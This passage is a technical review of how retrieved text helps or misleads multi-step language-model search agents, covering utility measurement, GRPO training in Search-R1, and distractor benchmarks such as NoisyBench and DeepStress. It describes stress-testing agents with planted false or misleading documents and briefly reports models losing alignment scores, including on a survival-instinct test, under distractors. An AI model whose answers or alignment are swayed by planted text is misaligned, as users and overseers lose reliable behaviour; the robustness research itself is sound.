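# Retrieval in multi-step language-model agents: when it helps, when it distracts, and how training can make its use selective

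## How agents use retrieval, and what counts as help or harm

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over several rounds. In each round, the model writes some reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, and reads the result. Retrieval means fetching stored text and adding it to the model's context, which is all the input the model has when it writes the next word. In the older, simpler arrangement, a search program fetches a few passages once and the model answers from them. A search agent queries a search engine or document store repeatedly, choosing each query based on what it has read so far. This lets it find facts that no single query would return, but a misleading result early on can also send all its later searches in the wrong direction.

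Researchers have tried to measure how often retrieval helps or harms an agent, what kind of text causes the harm, and whether training can make an agent rely on retrieved text only when it is useful. The answers depend a good deal on how researchers count help and harm, so both terms need careful definition.

### The loop and its growing context

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the loop its usual form by prompting a large model to alternate between thoughts, which are free text and change nothing outside the model, and actions, which a program carries out. For factual questions, the model could open a Wikipedia page by name, jump to the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. The program's output, such as the first five sentences of a page, was the observation.

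Each step consists of a thought, an action and an observation. *RAPO* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) writes step t as sₜ = (τₜ, αₜ, oₜ), with the three parts in that order, and a trajectory of n steps, from question to answer, as S = (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁). The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the question and all the steps so far. A passage that the agent fetches at step 2 is therefore still part of its input at step 10, unless the designer adds a mechanism to delete or summarise old text. Even if the passage is deleted, the thoughts and queries it influenced remain in the context.

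*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a trajectory that went wrong in this way. The agent had to name the director of a film whose cast included both Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the television series *Bonanza*. Its first search correctly identified the actor as Ray Teal. Two identical searches for a film with both men then returned the same account of Cochran's career. For the fourth search, the agent added the name of the director Sam Peckinpah to the query, though none of the printed passages mentions him, and the search engine returned a page about Peckinpah. The printed part of that page names neither actor, but the agent wrote that Peckinpah had directed *The Wild Bunch* with both of them in it and answered "Sam Peckinpah". The right answer was Louis King. Retrieval was only partly responsible for the error, because the agent had guessed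 Peckinpah before it retrieved the page it then used to support the guess.

Yao and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem. They labelled a sample of failed trajectories by hand and attributed 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had difficulty recovering. Reasoning errors, including getting stuck in repeated steps, made up 47%. Because the model dates from 2022 and the search tool was deliberately weak, the proportions matter less than the difficulty of separating the two kinds of failure.

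### What an agent can retrieve

Documents are the familiar case: encyclopedia passages, web pages, files. They bear on what is true.

An agent can also retrieve records of past attempts. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps complete records, called trajectories, from earlier tasks. It stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. When a new task arrives, the system uses the task description and the history so far as a query, finds the few closest trajectories, and adds them to the agent's instructions. It can retrieve once at the start or repeatedly during the task. For example, an agent that has to heat an object in a simulated kitchen may read how an earlier attempt found and cleaned one. The stored trajectories include failed attempts, so the agent has to work out which recorded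 actions are worth copying.

Zhang and colleagues retrieve a smaller unit, a single reasoning step written by another model. They split the other model's trajectories into steps and index each step by the history that preceded it. When the agent in training reaches a similar history, the system can insert the stored step in place of the one the agent would have written. The inserted step becomes part of the agent's own reasoning rather than evidence for it to weigh, and it may rest on an observation made while answering a different question.

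### Irrelevant, misleading and false text

Text is irrelevant if it does not bear on the question, false if it states something untrue, and misleading if it tends to draw the model toward a wrong answer. A passage can have one of these properties without the others. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) describes four types of misleading passage, none of which a careful reader would take for the answer. In an example of the first type, a model asked when Abraham Lincoln was born receives a passage with the birth date of his eldest son, Robert. The passage is true and does not answer the question, but it resembles an answer because it gives a Lincoln's birth date. The other types describe a hypothetical situation with a different answer, mention a wrong answer only to deny it, or present a wrong answer as a mere possibility ("may have been").

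A distractor is any text that does not help and may mislead. A hard negative is a distractor that closely resembles useful evidence, such as the passage on Robert Lincoln. A page about volcanoes would be an easy negative.

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, add trustworthiness to relevance and factuality, three properties that the everyday notion of a "bad source" tends to mix together. They define relevance as whether a document addresses the agent's query, factuality as whether its claims are correct, and trustworthiness as whether its style, structure and web address make it look credible, regardless of whether it is right. An experimenter can set each property separately. A correct document on a disreputable site and a false one on a respectable-looking site test different abilities, and only the false one gives the agent no outward sign of trouble.

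None of these labels determines whether a document did harm. A model that can answer correctly without retrieval may still do so after retrieving a false document, while a true document may lead it to a wrong answer.

### Measuring help and harm

Whether a piece of text helped is a question about what would have happened without it. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, turn this into a measurement. A model answers the same question twice, with identical filler text in its context, once with the retrieved item and once without it. The utility of the item for that question is the difference in reward:

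ΔU = R(with the item) − R(without the item)

The item helped if ΔU is positive, hurt if it is negative, and is labeled "unchanged" if it is zero. When answers are scored only as right (1) or wrong (0), retrieval can help only on questions the model would have got wrong without it, and can hurt only on questions the model would have got right.

Take 100 questions, of which a model answers 40 correctly on its own. Retrieval turns 15 wrong answers right and 6 right answers wrong.

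| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 34 | 6 |
| Wrong without retrieval | 15 | 45 |

The score rises from 40 to 49. Reporting only the 9-point gain would be accurate, but it would leave out the six questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval and incorrectly with it. The gain is also a poor guide to how retrieval would affect other models. Here, retrieval corrected 25% of the wrong answers (15 of 60) and made 15% of the right ones wrong (6 of 40). At the same rates, a stronger model that knew 80 of the 100 answers would gain 5 and lose 12, so its score would fall by 7 points.

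*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that retrieval corrected a GPT-3 model's wrong answers on 17% of questions and made its right answers wrong on 10%. The top passage contained the answer for 88% of the questions where retrieval helped but only 14% of those where it hurt, so most of the harm in this test came with failed searches.

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) calculates the net effect of retrieval as the share of unknown questions times the change in accuracy on them, plus the share of known questions times the change in accuracy on those. For a model with 7 billion parameters, which knew 18.5% of the answers, ordinary retrieval gave 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, a net loss of 3 points. When Pandey supplied a passage certain to contain the answer, the net gain was only 4.2 points, because the model still lost 41.6% of the answers it had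 known. The formula holds for any model, but these results should not be carried over to current agents. The models tested were small and compressed, they answered in a single pass, and the scoring required an exact match, which counted some wordy but correct answers as wrong.

Chance can also make retrieval appear to help or harm, and this problem is worse with agents. Suppose an agent answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, with or without retrieval. If it runs once each way on 100 such questions, about 21 will appear "helped" and another 21 "harmed", although retrieval had no effect. For a model that answers in one call at its most predictable setting, this random variation can be small. Yang and colleagues found that repeated runs within a session agreed on all 1,157 of their pairs of item and question, although moving the inserted text to another position changed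 10% of the labels. Search agents vary far more. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an unchanged rerun of an agent built on Qwen3.5 retrieved only 51% of the first 50 pages that the original run had retrieved. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence of whether retrieval helped or harmed on any one question. Researchers can run each condition several times and compare success rates, or compare groups of questions.

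When Yang and colleagues paired a stored page with a question chosen at random, the page "helped" in 11.8% of the cases where the model had been wrong and "hurt" in 14.5% of those where it had been right. These figures are upper limits on the background effect of inserting any text, because some of the pages did contain the answer. A study that reports harm at about the 14.5% rate has not shown that the content of its documents caused the harm.

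Finally, "without retrieval" needs a definition. Switching off the search tool measures the effect of all the agent's searches. Removing a single passage at step 2 measures the effect of that passage and everything that follows from it, since the agent will probably write a different query at step 3. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a model that takes no actions, but it is unavoidable in experiments on real agents.

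### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Much of the work on making agents selective uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, called rollouts. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Because it depends only on the final answer, nobody has to label which searches were sensible.

Data is on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy if another model or an earlier version of the same model did. Zhang and colleagues argue that purely on-policy training limits a model to behaviour it already shows occasionally, so they mix in another model's steps. Off-policy text can introduce new behaviour, but the model may give that text a very low probability, and learning from it can make training unstable.

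To follow how sure a model is as it works, researchers often compute the entropy of its next-token probabilities. If the model gives probability pⱼ to token j, the entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

The entropy is 1.39 (using natural logarithms) when four tokens are equally likely, and 0.17 when one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. The entropy of a step is the average over its tokens. Low entropy indicates only confidence, since a persuasive false document could lower it just as well as a true one.

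The method that most later work builds on is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of rollouts, and the advantage of a rollout measures how much better it scored than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts reach the correct answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for those in the other six. GRPO keeps each update small by limiting the credit for changing a token's probability, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

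If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes dividing by the standard deviation as a source of bias, because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. For retrieval, it matters more that an outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A pointless search in a successful rollout is reinforced as much as the search that found the answer, and a good search in a failed rollout is discouraged as much as the mistake that caused the failure. Training can separate good searches from bad ones only over many rollouts.

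### Search-R1, the basic recipe

Search-R1 applies this kind of training to a search agent, and many later systems are variations on it. It instructs the model to reason first, to write a query between two search markers if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between two answer markers. When the model writes a query, the system stops it, runs the search, and pastes the top three passages into the trajectory between separate markers, and then the model continues. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the system inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. A rollout ends with an answer or after four actions.

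Jin and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters (and later 14 billion) on two sets of factual questions, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for retrieval. The reward was 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for formatting or good queries. *ReSearch* (2025), published the same month, likewise used GRPO to train a model to search without examples of reasoning to imitate.

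The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model averaged 0.431 across seven question sets, compared with 0.304 for a model given retrieved passages once and 0.276 for one trained similarly but without search. When asked for the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious, the model without search wrongly named Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, looked her up and found McComb, Mississippi. It then ran an unnecessary third search, on McComb. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as self-verification, but it may equally be a habit that the reward didn't penalize.

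Under the definition above, exact matching could record harm where a person would see none. One printed "failure" concerns the title of the first album by the band Weezer. The retrieved passage describes the album as self-titled and often referred to as "The Blue Album". The agent answered "Weezer", but the reference answer was the nickname.

The score of 0.431 came from training with Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method that trains a second model to predict rewards instead of comparing rollouts within a group. GRPO learned faster but sometimes collapsed in long runs, and it scored 0.350 from the same starting model. When training started from a version already tuned to follow instructions, GRPO scored slightly higher, 0.396 compared with 0.385. The number of passages retrieved per search also affected the score, which was 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five.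 Jin and colleagues suspect that the extra passages at five were often noise, and that training on them led the model to make less use of what it retrieved.

Nearly everyone has kept the masking used in Search-R1, which leaves tokens supplied by the search engine out of the training loss. Without the mask, a correct answer would train the model to reproduce the Wikipedia passages that came before it, and a wrong answer would train it not to. Neither would teach it to search well. The retrieved tokens could also easily dominate the update, since a block of retrieved text can run to 500 tokens while a query takes perhaps ten. Masking raised the average score from 0.343 to 0.431 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.262 to 0.303 for the 3-billion-parameter one. Scores improved in 12 of the 14 comparisons on individual question sets, and the two exceptions were small losses for the smaller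 model.

Masking affects only what the model learns to write. The passages stay in the context and every later token depends on them, so a masked passage can mislead the agent as easily as an unmasked one. The agent can learn to resist bad text only through the tokens it writes itself, such as the thought in which it decides not to use a page, and these get the same single reward as everything else it wrote in the rollout.

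## Experiments that plant distractors in the context

The most direct way to test whether a piece of text distracts a model is to add it to the context. Experimenters take questions that the model can usually answer, add unhelpful text, change nothing else, and compare the scores. Since they chose the text and its position, the added text probably caused any drop in the score. Most of these experiments use a single prompt and involve no searching, so they measure how well a model answers despite distractors, but not how distractors get into an agent's context.

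### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 school arithmetic word problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added a sentence to each that left the answer unchanged. They called the result GSM-IC. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the model must work out how much she will spend on soap in a year, which is $48. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. The model answered $96 when prompted to reason step by step. When prompted to split the problem into smaller ones, it used ten months as the life of a bar of soap and answered $960.

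The main model was code-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3. With step-by-step prompting, it solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved 63.1% of the altered problems when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and 80.7% when it was on another topic. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems. That figure looks worse than it is, because each problem had about 40 altered versions, and a model with an independent 95% chance on each would get all 40 right only 13% of the time. Some of the average drop may also come from the choice of problems. They were picked because models had solved them, so they include a few lucky successes that even a harmless rewording could have undone.

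The model could still solve the problems. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions per problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of problems, and a majority vote raised accuracy to 88.1%. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, GSM-DC, to control both the amount of irrelevant material and the difficulty of the problem. It generates each problem from a graph. Every node is a quantity, such as the number of Zion Markets in a science park, and every link is a relation, such as "1 more than". One path through the graph leads to the answer, and the nodes off that path become irrelevant facts, worded like the relevant ones. The problems had between 1 and 15 irrelevant facts and needed two to five steps. They tested Grok-3-Beta,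 GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters.

All six models did worse as the number of irrelevant facts grew. On five-step problems, the share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one irrelevant fact to 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1's share fell from 26% to 2%. This score is strict, since one wrong equation fails the whole solution, and the share of correct final answers fell less.

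Yang and colleagues summarize the trend with a power law. If m is the number of irrelevant facts, the error rate grows roughly as

E(m) ∝ m^δ

where the exponent δ depends on the number of reasoning steps. For Grok-3-Beta it rose from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five, so irrelevant facts did more damage in longer problems. As a formula, though, it fits loosely at best. With an exponent of 0.49, going from one fact to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 3.8, whereas Grok-3-Beta's step errors went from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4.

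Agents should be especially vulnerable to distractors if the harm grows with the length of the chain of reasoning, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) gave Flan-T5-XL every passage it needed to answer a question and then added one distractor. Performance fell by more than 26% on questions that needed two passages, 13.5% on those that needed three and 14.4% on those that needed four. Dilution may explain part of this pattern, because one distractor makes up a third of the context for a two-passage question but only a fifth for a four-passage one. But a given number of irrelevant facts is also a smaller share of a longer problem in GSM-DC, where the harm still grew. Flan-T5-XL is also an old model, so GSM-DC is probably the better guide, at least for arithmetic.

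### Scoring how distracting a passage is

Retrieved passages range from plainly off-topic to nearly right, and Amiraz and colleagues set out to place them on a scale. They give a model a question q and a passage p that does not contain the answer, and tell it to answer from the passage or else to output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of the passage is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

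DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The score runs from 0 to 1. It takes little compute because the model only has to assign a probability to one reply, not generate text. The score is also high when a model ignores the instruction and answers from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to rank passages for the same question.

One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). A language model wrote a distracting passage that described a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and plainly warned that the belief is mistaken. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even when the prompt also contained the correct passage. A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in other films had a distracting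 effect of 0.34 for Falcon-3-3B and did not change its answer.

The language model invented passages of all four misleading types described earlier. Passages that presented a wrong answer as only a possibility distracted models most on average, and those on a related topic, such as the one about Robert Lincoln, distracted them least.

Ordinary search results were often more distracting than the invented passages. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those lower down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results by relevance, made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more distracting. This is probably because a better search program filters out the obviously useless passages, so the useless ones that remain are those that most resemble an answer.

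*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar effect. When the prompt contained the correct passage, adding one distractor from a general-purpose retriever cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. Adding one from a retriever trained with hard negatives instead cut it to 40.7%. This does not justify using weaker retrievers, because they also miss the correct passage more often.

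The distracting effect also predicts how much a passage will lower accuracy. Amiraz and colleagues placed the correct passage next to either a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was 81.1% with the correct passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor and 75.2% with a hard one. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the figures were 80.9%, 75.5% and 69.4%. Across seven models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The passages that were more distracting for one model were largely the same for the others, though the scores themselves could differ widely, as with the film song.

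Scoring passages one at a time misses the way they interact. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o each passage alone and marked the ones that led to a right answer. They then added those passages to the context one by one, and some of the combinations produced a wrong answer. The combinations that failed differed between the models. This example doesn't show how often such failures happen, and some of the changes may be chance variation between runs. If the effect is real, the utility ΔU defined earlier depends on the context as well as the passage, and a filter that checks passages individually cannot guarantee a harmless set.

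### NoisyBench

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) planted distractors in the contexts of stronger models, across a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing datasets. Three involve retrieved documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue), and three involve hard reasoning (BBEH-Mini, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and GPQA-Diamond). Another three concern alignment and test for self-awareness, survival instinct and social bias (BBQ). The last two test tool use in simulated retail and airline tasks.

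Each of the four conditions has 2,766 examples. In the clean condition the model sees only the original task. The others add a random document, a random chat between a user and a chatbot, or a hard negative that a language model wrote for that question. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help with the answer. These are the average scores:

| Model | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
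|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard negatives lowered every model's score the most, and the model that scored highest on clean questions was not the most robust. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 38% of its score to hard negatives, and gpt-oss-120b lost 30%.

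The averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can lower sharply. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears to lose about 80% of its performance under hard negatives, largely because its retail score falls from 10.2 to 0.8. Its arithmetic mean falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's arithmetic mean falls from 80.2 to 57.0, so its drop is large by either method.

The results also vary widely between tasks. Hard negatives cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on MultihopRAG from 84.0 to 33.0 and on the retail task from 74.8 to 25.2. Its scores fell much less on SealQA (65.6 to 64.0) and AIME (87.7 to 83.2). DeepSeek-R1-0528, however, lost little on MultihopRAG (70.0 to 63.3) and far more on AIME (76.0 to 41.4). An average over eleven datasets is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on any one of them.

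On the bias test, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Lee and colleagues cite the two larger drops as evidence that random text alone can misalign a model, but their table lists them under hard negatives. The results for gpt-oss-120b support the claim better, since its score on the survival-instinct test fell from 84.7 to 49.5 with random documents. On the same test, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost only about five points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost none.

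Lee and colleagues also tested reasoning models as agents, in a loop with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agent outscored the same model without tools on clean questions but scored below it in all three noisy conditions. The researchers suggest that an agent accepts tool outputs and other context without checking them, and that it carries wrong ideas from distractors into later planning steps. They also suggest that a contaminated context leads the agent to call its tools repeatedly, which brings in more irrelevant text. These explanations are plausible, but comparing final scores cannot distinguish between them.

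### Longer reasoning, uncertainty and attention

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, but in NoisyBench the longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity. From the least similar group to the most similar, accuracy fell and the number of reasoning tokens rose. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so having more to read does not explain the extra reasoning.

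Lee and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that more computation at answer time is associated with worse results. The longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a confusing distractor could both lengthen the reasoning and cause the mistake. The five groups also mix random documents, random chats and hard negatives, and the most similar group probably consists largely of hard negatives. A causal test would keep the distractor fixed and vary only how long the model can reason.

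The models' uncertainty, measured by the entropy of their output, also rose steadily as the number of hard negatives in the prompt went from zero to ten. The measure takes the ten highest token entropies in each answer, and a longer answer has more chances to contain high values, so some of the increase could be due to answer length.

For the third analysis, Lee and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it generates the next one. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple questions padded with irrelevant numbers. For instance, a question about owning a cat and a dog included the probability that the animals had certain body weights. The model put far more attention on the irrelevant numbers when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea of distraction well, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a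 model may also attend to a passage in order to rule it out as irrelevant.

### Whether random text can help

The losses from random documents in NoisyBench are hard to reconcile with a well-known earlier result. Cuconasu and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, and the smaller Phi-2. They gave each model a question, the passage with the answer and passages picked at random from Wikipedia. When the correct passage came last, next to the question, four random passages raised MPT's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.3%. Llama 2's accuracy dropped from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage but reached 58.6% with fourteen. Falcon did not improve. When the correct passage was farthest from the question, random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy to as little as 31%.

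Cuconasu and colleagues also ran a version closer to ordinary use, in which the model received whatever a retriever found. Llama 2 scored 18.7% with four retrieved passages and 25.3% when fifteen random passages were added, a relative gain of about 35%. Adding Reddit passages or strings of random words also raised the score. They conjectured that a model's attention sometimes concentrates on too few tokens, which can make its output degenerate, and that random text counteracts this.

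*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and MPT, obtained much the same results and then changed the set-up piece by piece. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if no passage contained it. The program also cut off every output after 15 tokens. Under these conditions, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the correct passage alone and 68.7% with twelve random passages added. The first score was low mainly because 73.6% of the outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by a fragment of the instruction, and nearly all of those counted as wrong. Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did best without random passages even under the original prompt.

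Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format the models were designed for, allowed 100 tokens instead of five, and removed the "NO-RES" option. Accuracy rose for every model and the benefit of noise disappeared. Llama 2 scored 81.3% with the correct passage alone and 78.9% with fourteen random passages added, Llama 3 fell from 87.0% to 85.1%, and the other three lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. The only remaining gain came under a differently worded prompt, where Qwen2.5 rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. The original study had also compressed its models to 4-bit numbers, but this did not cause the effect, which persisted at higher precision.

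So the random passages had mostly reduced the number of truncated, refused and malformed outputs, which the set-up itself had caused. It is still unclear why extra text does this, but little of the effect is left for the attention conjecture to explain. The same restrictions applied when Cuconasu and colleagues planted related passages, so the loss of nearly 14 points that one distractor caused in Llama 2 may also be an overestimate. The losses of 6 to 12 points that Amiraz and colleagues measured for hard distractors are probably more accurate for models of this size.

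### Newer models and distractors of equal length

Adding distractors also makes the context longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated the two. They took 270 questions about long documents and gave the model the source document alone or with two or four others. Some of the added documents were hard negatives, which a search had found on the same topic and which did not contain the answer. The random documents were hard negatives belonging to other questions, so both kinds had similar lengths and origins. The models were gpt-5-mini, gemini-3.5-flash and grok-4.3, and the scores are percentages of correct answers:

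| Added documents | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Two hard negatives | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Four hard negatives | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

With hard negatives, gpt-5-mini scored 3 to 4 points lower than with random documents of similar length, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the two context sizes (p = 0.016). Gemini-3.5-flash's scores barely changed, and with four added documents it scored slightly higher with hard negatives than with random ones. Grok-4.3's scores fell mainly with four documents. Each score comes from a single run, and the hard-negative contexts were somewhat longer with four documents, at a median of about 383,000 characters compared with about 362,000 for the random ones.

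These effects are far smaller than those in NoisyBench, where hard negatives cut some scores by more than half. Luo and colleagues tested newer models, but they also used different distractors. Theirs were real documents that happened to share a topic with the source, whereas NoisyBench used text that a language model had written to distract from one particular question. Nobody has tested the same models on both sets of distractors, so the smaller effects could be due to the models, the distractors or both. None of the experiments described here includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

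### What planted text leaves out

In all these experiments, the experimenters chose the distractors, whereas a search agent retrieves its distractors through its own queries. If its reasoning already favors a wrong answer, it will tend to search for that answer and find pages that seem to support it, as the Search-R1 agent did when it added Sam Peckinpah's name to a query. Planted text has no such connection to the model's mistakes, so these experiments may understate the harm distractors do.

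In other ways, these experiments may exaggerate how much distractors harm agents. An agent can check a doubtful passage against a second source, which a model given a single prompt cannot do. The GSM-IC problems also break readers' expectation that the numbers in a school arithmetic problem matter, an expectation they don't have of a page of search results.

The experimenter also decides how often distractors appear and, in most of the question-answering tests, always includes the correct passage. A loss of 10 points per hard distractor is therefore not an estimate of the total loss in practice, which depends on how often a search returns such passages and how often it misses the evidence. Estimating the total loss requires documents that change with each query the agent writes, which simulated search engines provide.

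## Simulated search engines that return poor documents

In a simulated search engine, a language model writes the search results after the agent sends its query, so an experimenter can control the quality of the results without guessing what the agent will look for. Rousseau and colleagues built DeepStress on this idea.

### How DeepStress works

Each time the agent searches, a program intercepts the call and randomly assigns three yes-or-no labels, for trustworthiness, relevance and factuality, with probabilities set by the experimenter. If factuality is set to 50%, for example, each document has an even chance of being true. The program then instructs the model Gemma-4-31B to write a document that fits the labels. The agent receives only this document, which is about 100 words long and has a title and a web address.

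The writing model bases true documents on evidence supplied with the question set, and it is instructed to put severe errors in false ones. Untrustworthy documents read like clickbait and carry an address from a list of misleading and fake websites. For an irrelevant document, the program gives the model a different question and has it write a sound page about that one. For a query on Debussy's innovations in orchestral color, the false page described a 17th-century composer who invented the rules of the fugue. The untrustworthy page was accurate but began "OMG you won't believe", and the irrelevant page covered a siege of Sparta in 272 BC.

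Three people checked a sample of 50 documents. Their judgments matched the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factuality. In 13 of 69 judgments, they found errors in a document that was meant to be correct, so even the best condition probably contained some false text.

Rousseau and colleagues tested 12 systems. Six were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other six were small open models trained to search: Search-R1, AutoRefine, ASearcher, SpiqaDR, and DR-Tulu with and without its written reasoning. Each system answered 200 HotpotQA questions, which need a few facts from Wikipedia, and 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, which need persistent searching under several constraints. They did this under seven conditions, one with every property at 100% and six with a single property lowered to 50% or 0%. This produced 33,600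 trajectories, each limited to 100 searches.

### How the agents responded

Average correctness fell from 0.66 at full quality to 0.57 at 50% and 0.30 at 0%. These averages combine three very different effects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the 12 systems:

| Property lowered | At 100% | At 50% | At 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 66 | 65 | 57 |
| Relevance | 66 | 58 | 18 |
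| Factuality | 66 | 48 | 17 |

When every document was bad, irrelevant and false documents reduced correctness by similar amounts. When half were bad, false documents reduced it by 18 points and irrelevant ones by 8. An agent that gets an irrelevant page can search again, but it can mistake a false page on the right subject for an answer.

SpiqaDR abstained on 38.0% of questions when the search returned nothing relevant, but on only 15.2% when everything it returned was false. DR-Tulu answered wrongly 33.8% of the time when nothing was relevant and 59.1% when everything was false. GPT-5-mini at low effort was an exception, with about 25% wrong answers in both cases.

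Systems also failed in different ways when the search engine returned no relevant documents. Search-R1's wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%, and it never abstained. GPT-5-mini at low effort abstained on 44.0% of questions, up from 14.0%. At high effort it kept searching and hit the 100-search limit in 70.0% of runs, up from 32.0%. Some small models mainly failed to follow the required format. AutoRefine, for example, did not close its answer properly in 61.9% of runs, up from 18.2%.

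Rousseau and colleagues attribute the contrast between Search-R1 and the GPT-5 models to training, arguing that narrow rewards make agents brittle. Search-R1 fits that account, because the version they tested was rewarded during training for correct answers and proper formatting, so a properly formatted guess could never score worse than an abstention. But the GPT-5 models differ from Search-R1 in much more than their rewards, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

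The trustworthiness results are harder to judge because the disreputable-looking pages were still true. Search-R1's accuracy stayed at about 79% regardless of how the pages looked. GPT-5-mini's accuracy at high effort fell from 63.2% to 33.0%, mostly because it kept searching until it ran out of calls. Search-R1 looks better here only because DeepStress makes appearance independent of truth. On the web, some suspicion would be useful, since clickbait sites are presumably wrong more often than reference works.

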